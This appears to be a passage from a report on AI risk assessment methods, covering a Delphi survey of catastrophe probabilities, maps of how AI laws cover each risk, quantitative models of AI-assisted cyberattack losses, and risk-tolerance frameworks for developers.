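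Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12 percent each); and power centralization, and inequality and unemployment (11 percent each). All 24 risks stayed at or above 5 percent. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks that started high, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, which fell by 8 percentage points to 9 percent. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, but higher estimates can also fall further, and the study's results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

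Saeri and colleagues also asked all the panellists to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization rank near the top on all these measures, so their high ranking is the study's most dependable result. The first two overlap heavily with the risks that the EU's Code and the American state laws single out, but power centralization is on neither list. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes a similar pattern in American policy, where cybersecurity and misuse get quick attention and labour impacts and concentrated power get much less.

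### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated seven groups on vulnerability and responsibility, each on a five-point scale. AI users and "affected stakeholders", meaning people subject to AI decisions whether or not they use AI, had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected stakeholders scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks, while developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors", which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, mostly scored 4 or 5. Companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data were among the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors.

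Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and medicine have the same split, in which passengers and patients bear the harm while manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. Those industries have binding standards, liability and enforcement to make the responsible parties act. An AI developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers won't be enough.

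The responsibility scores are harder to use than the vulnerability scores. Panellists gave a single number for responsibility, which the survey defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. One panellist rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud because their job is to hold others to account, just as a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Another argued that the companies deploying AI are primarily responsible for privacy, because they decide what data to collect and how long to keep it. These disputes are about who ought to act, so better evidence wouldn't settle them.

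Agreement also varied by rating. The study's test for consensus was met by 81 percent of the group and risk pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The test required at least 90 percent of answers to fall within one point of the median and a minimum share to match the median exactly. That minimum is 60 percent in the paper's methods section but 50 percent in its supplement.

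### What the probabilities mean

The survey's numbers are averages of personal beliefs, although TechTarget reported that the survey "puts hard numbers behind a warning". Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the averages as real-world frequencies. An average of 20 percent could mean that every expert said 20 percent, or that a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

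The averages also depend on who was asked. The researchers invited people from their own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers and approached professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of 826 people completed the survey, which suggests that roughly 110 of the 272 panellists came through the other two. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk. Of the 211 whose region the supplement lists, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. Nine panellists worked for frontier AI companies.

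People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Panellists also estimated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had a different panel, ranging from 163 people for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent, but its estimate came from the smallest panel. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or the analysis.

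#### Why the probabilities can't be added

Suppose each of the 18 risks had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding the probabilities gives 180 percent, which is impossible. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent, if the risks were independent, and 10 percent if all 18 were labels for the same event.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability. The categories overlap a good deal, so the same imagined disaster may appear several times in the results. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics and governance failure cause much of their harm by making other disasters more likely, which is why one panellist gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

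#### What counts as a catastrophe

More than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses both count as level 5. If the two minimums were equivalent, a life would be worth $100,000. Level 5 also includes human extinction, so a high probability of catastrophe doesn't show which kind the experts had in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match across areas of harm, and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10 percent.

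The financial scale has a gap: "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. In the pilot, "catastrophic" started at $10 billion. The six experts who tested the survey found that too low, and estimates already put the yearly damage from some risks above it. The researchers raised the minimum to $100 billion but didn't add a level in between, to keep the survey manageable. One panellist asked which category to use for losses in the gap. Some experts may have rounded up and others down, so the direction of the error is unknown.

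It is also unclear whether losses should be counted by event, by year or over the whole period. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, says it asked how likely each level of harm was to occur "over the next 5 years". At least one panellist took the threshold to be $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. On that reading, AI-enabled fraud costing $25 billion a year would be catastrophic, but someone who looked at each year separately would put it in the gap.

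Panellists could also differ over what to compare the harm with. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level even in a future that was good for society overall. In a comment on Slattery's forum post *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all causes and not just AI. If they barely changed, Grilo suggested, AI might just have become associated with dangers that already existed. The study has no all-cause estimates for comparison, so it can't show how much of the risk AI adds.

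#### Different ideas of mitigation

The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts on a particular budget. They accept that the experts may have imagined different policies, and the published comments suggest that they did. One expert, commenting on dangerous capabilities, pictured controls on computing power, mandatory tests before deployment and incident reporting. Another, commenting on power centralization, assumed that the measures would target safety and not address competition. That assumption alone would keep the risk of power centralization high, so the 11 percent figure is weak evidence that policies such as antitrust couldn't reduce it.

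#### Comparison with earlier forecasts

Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, published in 2023, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's threshold is 1 million deaths, and an event can also qualify without any deaths, so the two sets of estimates can't be compared directly.

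The tournaments are more useful as a warning about experts. Research on long-range forecasts has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because general forecasters may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. They add that their results are broadly within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. However, estimates of 20 percent and 2 percent for the same risk would also be within an order of magnitude of each other.

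These problems affect the absolute numbers more than the broad ranking. If every expert exaggerated by the same factor, the order of the risks would stay the same. The comparison with safety limits in other industries is less secure. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, citing American guidance that includes rules for dam safety. This comparison holds only if the 10 percent is roughly right and "catastrophe" means much the same thing in both cases.

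### Ranking by urgency and reversibility

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rank risks without estimating probabilities. They judge urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. They judge potential consequences by how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Together these give four situations, each with its own response:

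| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local in each incident | Rapid response, including incident reporting, warnings and help for victims |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with ways to take over or roll back the system afterwards |
| Lower, because harm builds up gradually | Widespread | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |
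| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine management and periodic review |

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude from model evaluations, incident records and expert assessments that the most pressing areas are misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and failures in critical systems. An OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, and more in the first eight months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The monitor collects media reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater press coverage.

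The method has no numerical thresholds, so two assessors could place the same risk in different rows, and it can't rank two risks within a row. It also isn't fully independent of the Delphi study, since Ó hÉigeartaigh is an author of both. Its advantage is that it separates damage people can repair from damage they can't. The Delphi scale gives losses above its financial threshold for catastrophe the same top score as a permanent dictatorship. One Delphi panellist argued that AI-driven cyberattacks already exceed that threshold, but compared them to earthquakes, after which prepared communities rebuild.

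### How the two methods rank fraud

Fraud and scams are not among the Delphi study's five most severe risks or the five most often named as top concerns. With pragmatic mitigations, they have less than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator that could fund only five priorities would therefore leave out fraud and choose risks such as dangerous capabilities and weapons.

Under the second method, fraud is among the first risks to address. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and obtain money or account access. Each incident has few victims, but criminals can repeat the method cheaply and many times. The priority is therefore to report cases quickly, warn potential victims and coordinate among platforms and institutions. Banks, phone companies and police forces would do much of that work, whereas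 the Delphi panel placed primary responsibility for most risks on model developers and governance actors.

Both methods would probably treat an AI-designed pathogen as a high priority, because the Delphi panel ranked weapons near the top and the second method prioritizes irreversible harm.

Fraud's low position in the Delphi ranking also depends on where the researchers set the financial threshold. One panellist believed that AI-enabled scams already cost more than $20 billion a year. If that is right, and the minimum for catastrophe had stayed at $10 billion, fraud would almost certainly have qualified and might well have topped the list, even though it would have been no more urgent.

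A developer deciding what to test before release should give more weight to severe and irreversible risks, while a consumer protection agency has good reason to start with fraud. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh allow cases within one risk area to fall into different rows, so neither should treat an area's label as fixed. For example, one Delphi panellist described criminals using AI to deceive someone with privileged access to a hospital, power grid or water system. This is fraud, but warning the victims afterwards would be too late. The panellist gave severe harm from this a 5 percent chance.

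## Checking which risks existing laws and policies cover

A ranking shows which risks deserve attention first, but not whether anyone already has a duty to deal with them. To find out, researchers score how much laws and policies cover each risk on a list, then look for the risks with little coverage. The method can handle hundreds of documents, but it measures only what is in their text.

### The procedure

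A coverage check has six steps, and a choice made at any of them can change the result.

1. Assemble the documents. Decide which countries, dates and types of instrument to include, and whether bills that never passed belong in the collection.
2. Choose a list of risks. A risk that isn't on the list can't show up as a gap.
3. Write a scoring rubric that separates silence, a passing mention and an actual requirement.
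4. Classify each document against each risk, and keep the passage that justifies each score.
5. Validate the scores by having people score a sample without seeing the original results.
6. Compare coverage with need, using a separate estimate of how serious each risk is. Low coverage of a trivial risk is not a problem.

Classification takes the most labour. Scoring 684 documents against 24 risks and 14 sectors requires almost 26,000 judgements, so projects on this scale have used language models to do it.

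### A map of more than 1,000 documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the Delphi study, works with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to map AI governance documents. The map covers more than 1,000 documents as they stood on 23 March 2026 and uses the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository as its list of risks.

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. It includes only documents that directly and substantively address the development, deployment or use of AI, as Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. This rule excludes a bill that mentions AI only in its opening findings. It also excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but it would include a recent regulation that applied the Act to discriminatory AI. The archive splits up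 large laws on mixed subjects, so AI provisions in one annual defence act can become several documents.

The project gives each document a score from 1 to 3 for every risk and sector:

| Score | For a risk | For a sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | No mention | No mention |
| 2. Minimal | A few sentences at most, with no specific measures | A few sentences at most, with little on how to govern AI in that sector |
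| 3. Good | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more | Explicit measures, controls or obligations, typically several sentences |

A document must address the risk itself to score above 1. For example, a document that describes an oversight board doesn't count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how such a board might fail.

### Errors in the classification

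In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted the method on more than 950 documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. A systematic validation study is under way, and the team relies on spot-checks in the meantime.

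Six documents are too few to test a classifier on rare risks. The model later flagged multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents interact, in 9 of 684 American federal documents. At that rate, a random sample of six would have only about an 8 percent chance of including a document that mentions them. Small error rates also distort the counts of rare risks most. If the model wrongly flagged multi-agent risks in just 1 percent of the documents, it would produce about seven false positives, nearly as many as the nine documents it reported.

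The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports one bias in the model, which tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text contains governance-related language. This particularly affects "governance failure", which the project lists among the most covered risks. The Initiative's earlier *AI Governance Map* page warned that the model handled this category too poorly to support that conclusion. The bias makes high coverage scores suspect, but it doesn't weaken findings that coverage of other risks is low.

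The bias may be in the opposite direction for sectors. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the project's April 2026 update in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, reports that accurate sector scores depend heavily on explicit sector terms in the text. The model could therefore miss a rule on credit scoring that never refers to finance or banks.

People also disagree about these texts. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 AGORA documents to two pairs of annotators, who chose which of 77 thematic tags applied to each. Agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.43 for the worst tag. The tags are separate from the MIT risk scores, so this test doesn't validate the language model. But it suggests that an assessor should check agreement for each risk, because a good average can hide a category that annotators apply inconsistently.

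### What American federal documents cover

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the project's scores to study 684 federal documents, both enacted and proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They measured coverage by breadth, the share of all the documents that mention a risk or sector, and depth, the share of those documents that reach a "good" score for it. For example, 160 documents mention fraud, a breadth of 23.4 percent (160/684), and 62 of those reach a "good" score, a depth of 38.8 percent (62/160).

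| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities | 332 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 38.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
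| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 11.1% |

No risk is covered in detail by more than half of the documents that mention it. The highest share, 44.7 percent, is for exposure to toxic content, which only 38 documents mention. Widely mentioned risks are often covered only briefly. Almost half the documents mention the security of AI systems, for example, but fewer than a quarter of those go into detail. A third as many documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, but the share that goes into detail is nearly twice as high.

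Coverage differs most from the Delphi ranking on power centralization, which the panel put among the five most severe risks. Only one of the 684 federal documents covers it well. Only one covers multi-agent risks well, and none mentions the welfare of AI systems. Percentages based on so few documents are unstable. If a second of the nine documents on multi-agent risks covered them well, the depth for that risk would double.

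Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more detailed coverage when they fit an established regulatory category, such as privacy or security. Coverage is thinner where harm builds up indirectly or nobody is clearly responsible for it. Even on security, some documents direct an agency to draw up a roadmap without giving it criteria for assessing vulnerabilities.

Coverage is just as uneven across sectors. National security appears in 415 documents and public administration in 392, each with a depth of about 68 percent. Health care and social assistance appears in 170, and finance and insurance in only 93, each with a depth of about 39 percent.

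The wider MIT map also records which stage of the AI lifecycle a document addresses, using the OECD's six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents mention risks most often at deployment and during operation and monitoring, and less often during data collection and processing. By deployment, it is too late for a developer to take some precautions, such as leaving dangerous biological material out of the training data. Documents tend to mention societal risks and risks specific to frontier AI at only a few stages.

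According to the newsletter's summary of the update, the classifier doesn't reliably distinguish deployment from operation, so their relative ranking means little. That error is less likely to explain the contrast with data collection. The OECD scheme has no separate stage for a developer's own use of a model before release, so the map can't show how well documents cover internal deployment.

### Measuring the mismatch

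To compare coverage with need, Hung and colleagues used the Delphi panel's ratings of how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. They calculated two scores for every pair of risk and sector. Attention divergence uses breadth alone:

*attention divergence = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − sector share*

The first part converts the panel's median rating from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale. Sector share is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector.

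For finance and fraud, the panel reached consensus with a median of 5 out of 5, which converts to 1. Only 20 percent of the documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the attention divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80.

Integrated governance divergence adds depth:

*adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth*

*integrated divergence = (vulnerability − 1) / 4 − √(sector share × adjusted depth)*

The 0.1 is a floor, which ensures that a sector with only brief mentions still gets some credit. Multiplying share by depth before taking the square root penalises a sector that does badly on either one. With finance's overall depth of 38.7 percent as a stand-in for its depth on fraud in particular, the calculation is:

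- adjusted depth: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.387 = 0.448
- coverage: √(0.20 × 0.448) = 0.30
- integrated divergence: 1 − 0.30 = 0.70

The stand-in doesn't matter much. The answer would be 0.86 if no document covered the pair well and 0.55 if all of them did.

Hung and colleagues score each sector by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Large mismatches therefore count for more than they would in a plain average. For example, two divergences of 0.5 would give a score of 0.50, while 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.64, although both pairs average 0.5. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that gets more attention than its vulnerability suggests can score as badly as one that gets less. Most divergences are positive, which limits this problem.

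Finance has the largest mismatch of any sector on breadth. When depth is included, finance and health care have the two highest scores, and information and national security look worse than on breadth alone. The result for finance holds when AI welfare, which no document mentions, is left out and when the floor is halved to 0.05.

The score is useful for ranking sectors, but 0.80 doesn't mean that finance lacks 80 percent of the rules it needs. For a sector with the top vulnerability rating, attention divergence would reach zero only if every document on a risk mentioned that sector. That isn't a sensible goal for fraud, because the repository's fraud category also includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery. A law against sexual deepfakes doesn't need to mention banks, but it still lowers the share of documents that mention finance.

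The paper's appendix also swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories. This is probably just a mistake in the table, but if the classifier used the swapped definitions, the figures for fraud would describe weapons. Anyone relying on those figures should therefore check a few of the underlying documents.

### A smaller set, scored by hand

A language model is unnecessary when the set of documents is small. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 prominent instruments against 29 risks. They include laws, voluntary standards, international declarations and company policies, among them the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

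- 0: the instrument does not address the risk
- 1: it mentions the risk but has no operative provisions
- 2: it contains specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices
- 3: it backs specific provisions with audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body

This rubric has an advantage over the MIT one because it separates enforceable duties from detailed advice. The mean score across all 609 combinations of instrument and risk was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories, giving 168 combinations of instrument and category. Of these, 58 percent scored 0, 30 percent scored 1, 10 percent scored 2 and 2 percent (three or four combinations) scored 3. Nearly all the top scores came from the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

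Alignment and control had the highest category average, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. Franklin thinks institutions focus on risks that their existing tools, such as safety evaluations, can address. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but only 0.3 on economic risks. The AI Act scored 1.3 on alignment and control.

Some of these numbers conflict. Franklin writes that no company policy scored 3 on any individual risk. If so, no policy could average more than 2 in a category, yet Anthropic's averages 2.3 in two categories. Franklin appears to have done the scoring alone, and a second scorer might have caught this. The excerpts and reasoning behind the scores are public, so others can check the scores.

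A low mean score doesn't reliably indicate a gap either. Suppose one binding law fully covers a risk and the other 20 instruments don't mention it. The mean is 3/21, or 0.14, although every company subject to the law has an enforceable duty. If all 21 instruments mention the risk, the mean is 1.0 even if none of them requires any action. An assessor should check the highest score that applies to a given developer before the average. Scores also go out of date. Franklin published in April 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect that August.

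### Whether countries can act

A country may have a law on a risk but no means of carrying it out. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh scored institutions and practical arrangements in 24 countries. They based their 22 indicators on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statute requires anyone to report AI incidents. Researchers looked for public evidence on each question up to 31 August 2026. Records of action, such as investigations or emergency exercises, had to date from 2024 or later.

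Each country then received a tier for each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The tiers depend on set conditions, not on a points total. For incident reporting, a country reaches tier A only if it has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of an authority receiving or handling a specific incident. A country with the channel and the duty but no such record gets a B. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements" and calculate no overall score for any country.

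| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms | 14 |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |
| Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies | 6 |
| Mitigating risks and controlling deployment | 5 |
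| Governing data, supply chains and open-source models | 5 |

The weakest indicators require records of action for the top tiers, so their low numbers are better evidence of a practical shortfall than a count of paragraphs would be.

The ratings can also mislead because no country can reach tier A on deployment control unless one of its authorities has suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. A country with strong powers that it hasn't yet needed to use would miss the top tiers, which may help explain why only five countries reached them. The assessment also ignores general cybersecurity and data-protection rules unless they specifically address AI, and a "no" means only that researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and the selection partly depended on how much information was public, so the proportions don't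 represent the world as a whole.

### Why thin text does not prove a gap

Leaving out general law matters most for finance, the sector at the top of the mismatch ranking. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and banks are already extensively regulated, but AGORA includes such laws only if they specifically address AI. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that AI may create problems in finance and health care that general rules don't fully address, such as opaque decisions. The vulnerability ratings don't show whether existing rules are enough, because a panellist might have rated finance as extremely vulnerable despite those rules or without considering them.

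State law is missing from the federal study too. Its 684 documents include none of the statutes from California, New York and Illinois that are the American laws aimed most directly at frontier developers. As a picture of American law, the study therefore omits the duties that matter most to those companies.

A document's legal status can skew the results in the opposite direction. A detailed bill that died in committee can score 3, so a risk may look well covered when no legal duty exists. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the MIT update, only 44 percent of the documents classed as binding law were in force, while 43 percent were defunct and 12 percent were still proposals. These figures describe the whole map, not the federal study, but they show that many documents counted as binding law impose no current duties.

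Counting also gives every document equal weight. One federal document is a single section of a flood-forecasting act, which sets up a research fellowship and names AI as a possible research priority. It counts as much as a major executive order. Splitting the annual defence acts into parts probably raises the count for national security, which appears in more documents than any other sector.

Most of the documents in the wider map are American, so its totals are weak evidence about other countries. The EU's Code of Practice sets out detailed duties on four of the most serious risks, but it would count as only one document in a collection of over 1,000. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that most documents refer to "AI systems" or "AI models" in general, with little emphasis on frontier systems. Coverage might therefore be low because the collection is mostly about ordinary uses of AI.

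Longer rules are also not necessarily more effective. A one-sentence ban with a heavy fine could change a company's behaviour more than ten pages of reporting procedures, but the ten pages would score higher on the MIT rubric. Hung and colleagues accept that their depth measure can't show whether a rule is technically feasible or works in practice. Drafters may treat a risk briefly to keep the rules flexible, or they may mention it only symbolically, with no plan to address it.

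### Confirming a gap

To confirm a gap, an assessor has to consider a particular event, not just a category of risk. Suppose a criminal clones a bank customer's voice and persuades the bank to transfer the customer's savings. The criminal has broken the law, but the police may never find them. It is therefore useful to ask whether the developer of the voice model, the phone company or the bank could have prevented the loss.

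For each of them, the assessor looks for a duty that is in force and applies to this case. The search has to include banking, consumer and telecommunications law, state law, and any official guidance on how older rules apply to AI. The assessor then identifies which authority is responsible for enforcement, whether it has the staff and access it needs, and whether it has ever acted on a similar case. Finally, the assessor considers whether anyone can measure compliance, for example by testing the bank's identity checks against cloned voices.

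The actual gap may be quite different from the score. If banks must already use checks that a cloned voice can't defeat, and a regulator tests those checks, the gap is small despite a divergence of 0.80. If the law places a duty only on the criminal, the gap is real but narrower than a general lack of AI rules in finance. Lawmakers could close it with one amendment to banking law, which might never appear in a count of AI documents.

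Multi-agent risks look like a more promising place to look for a gap than finance, although finance ranks first in the index. For example, AI purchasing agents from several companies, each working as its developer intended, could together drive up the price of a medicine and leave pharmacies out of stock. Competition and contract laws may apply, but they were written for people and firms that make agreements. Hung and colleagues note that agents' contractual obligations and accountability for harm remain underdeveloped. The EU's Code lists a tendency to collude with other models as a possible source of risk, but this leaves open who must test several companies' agents together, which no single developer can easily do.

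Power centralization falls somewhere between the two. Federal AI documents barely mention it, but competition law already limits what dominant companies may do, so the gap for markets is smaller than it looks from those documents alone. Competition law offers much less protection if the government is the one gaining power.

Before reporting any of these cases as a gap, the assessor should ask a lawyer or regulator who works in the field to look for a rule that already covers it. A language model can search the text of far more laws than a person can, but it may lack information about which provisions an agency enforces.

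## Modelling how harm would occur and setting limits

To model a risk, an assessor starts from a particular event, such as a criminal group using an AI model to break into small companies and hold their data to ransom. The assessor divides the event into steps, estimates how likely each step is and what damage would follow, and identifies the steps that the AI model makes easier. The assessor can then compare the result with a limit set in advance.

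### Writing the chain

The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers combine event trees, which trace what could happen after something goes wrong, with fault trees, which work back from a disaster to the failures that could cause it. In an invented example, a nuclear plant loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in 100. The yearly chance of overheating by this route is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million.

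Multiplying the probabilities gives the right result only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If the same flood that cuts outside power can also disable the generators, they will fail far more often than one time in 1,000 when the plant needs them.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted this approach to people who misuse AI. They describe the risk with four factors:

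*expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success*

Modellers estimate the number of attackers and the number of attempts separately because AI can draw in new criminals as well as speed up existing ones. They usually need to break down the chance of success further. If an attacker must complete every step, they multiply the chances of completing each one. If either of two independent routes would work and the attacker can try both, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail. For routes that work 20 and 30 percent of the time, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44 percent.

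Breaking an attack into steps shows where an AI model would matter most. A hypothetical attack with four steps that succeed 90, 90, 10 and 90 percent of the time would succeed 7.3 percent of the time overall. An AI model that raised one of the easy steps to 99 percent would increase the overall rate only to 8 percent, while one that raised the hard step from 10 to 20 percent would double it to 14.6 percent.

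Adding steps to a risk model doesn't always improve it. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a test, but each extra step forces the assessor to specify how the attacker proceeds, and real attackers may do something else. An expert who estimates only whether a state's hackers would get into a network can allow for routes that the model leaves out.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

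Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They first used incident data, case studies and expert review to estimate what each risk would be without AI. To test the review process, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

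They then linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Experts estimated each factor for criminals with full access to an AI model, assuming that a given task was the hardest the model could solve. An assessor can reuse these estimates for a new model once they have its test scores.

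Modelling how harm would occur takes a lot of expert time. One research team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round Delphi study of a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce the estimates by playing five invented specialists.

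A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. In each run, it picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and recorded the loss. Thousands of runs showed how widely the total could vary.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. A hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in the benchmarks raised expected losses further, partly because it could do tasks that had been bottlenecks, such as writing sophisticated attack code against large infrastructure. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios. The researchers also paired small and large targets to see whether AI let criminals attack better-defended victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware, and the results for infrastructure were mixed.

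The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the expected loss fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which excludes high values that raise the average. The falls may therefore partly be an artefact.

In the ransomware scenario, the estimates depended heavily on who made them. Human experts put the increase in total risk much higher than simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. If the human experts are right, eight of the nine results may therefore be too low. But the human experts weren't always careful, and one gave an estimate with AI that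 was a third of the figure without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the estimates more useful for comparing risks.

### Setting a tolerance and pairing the indicators

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires both an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. The American aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

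In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to use such limits for AI. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability, for example by allowing at most a 10 percent yearly chance that an AI model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

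Staff can't observe a yearly probability while they train a model, so the developer translates the tolerance into two kinds of indicator that staff can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as how often testers get past them. The developer pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold. When the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they do.

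The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. A developer that wants to build a more capable model under the same tolerance needs stronger safeguards. If none exist, it must limit the model's capability or openly accept more risk. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench must have a set level of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. By October 2025, eight months after they published the example, a real model was close to that score. Security takes a long time to build, so they recommend doing most of this work before the final training run.

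Controls come in three kinds. Containment limits who can access the model, deployment measures limit what users can do with it, and assurance processes provide positive evidence that a dangerous model won't cause harm. In early 2025, no assurance process could give strong guarantees for large language models. Campos and colleagues also want developers to watch for signs outside the company, such as growing criminal use of AI.

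### A worked example

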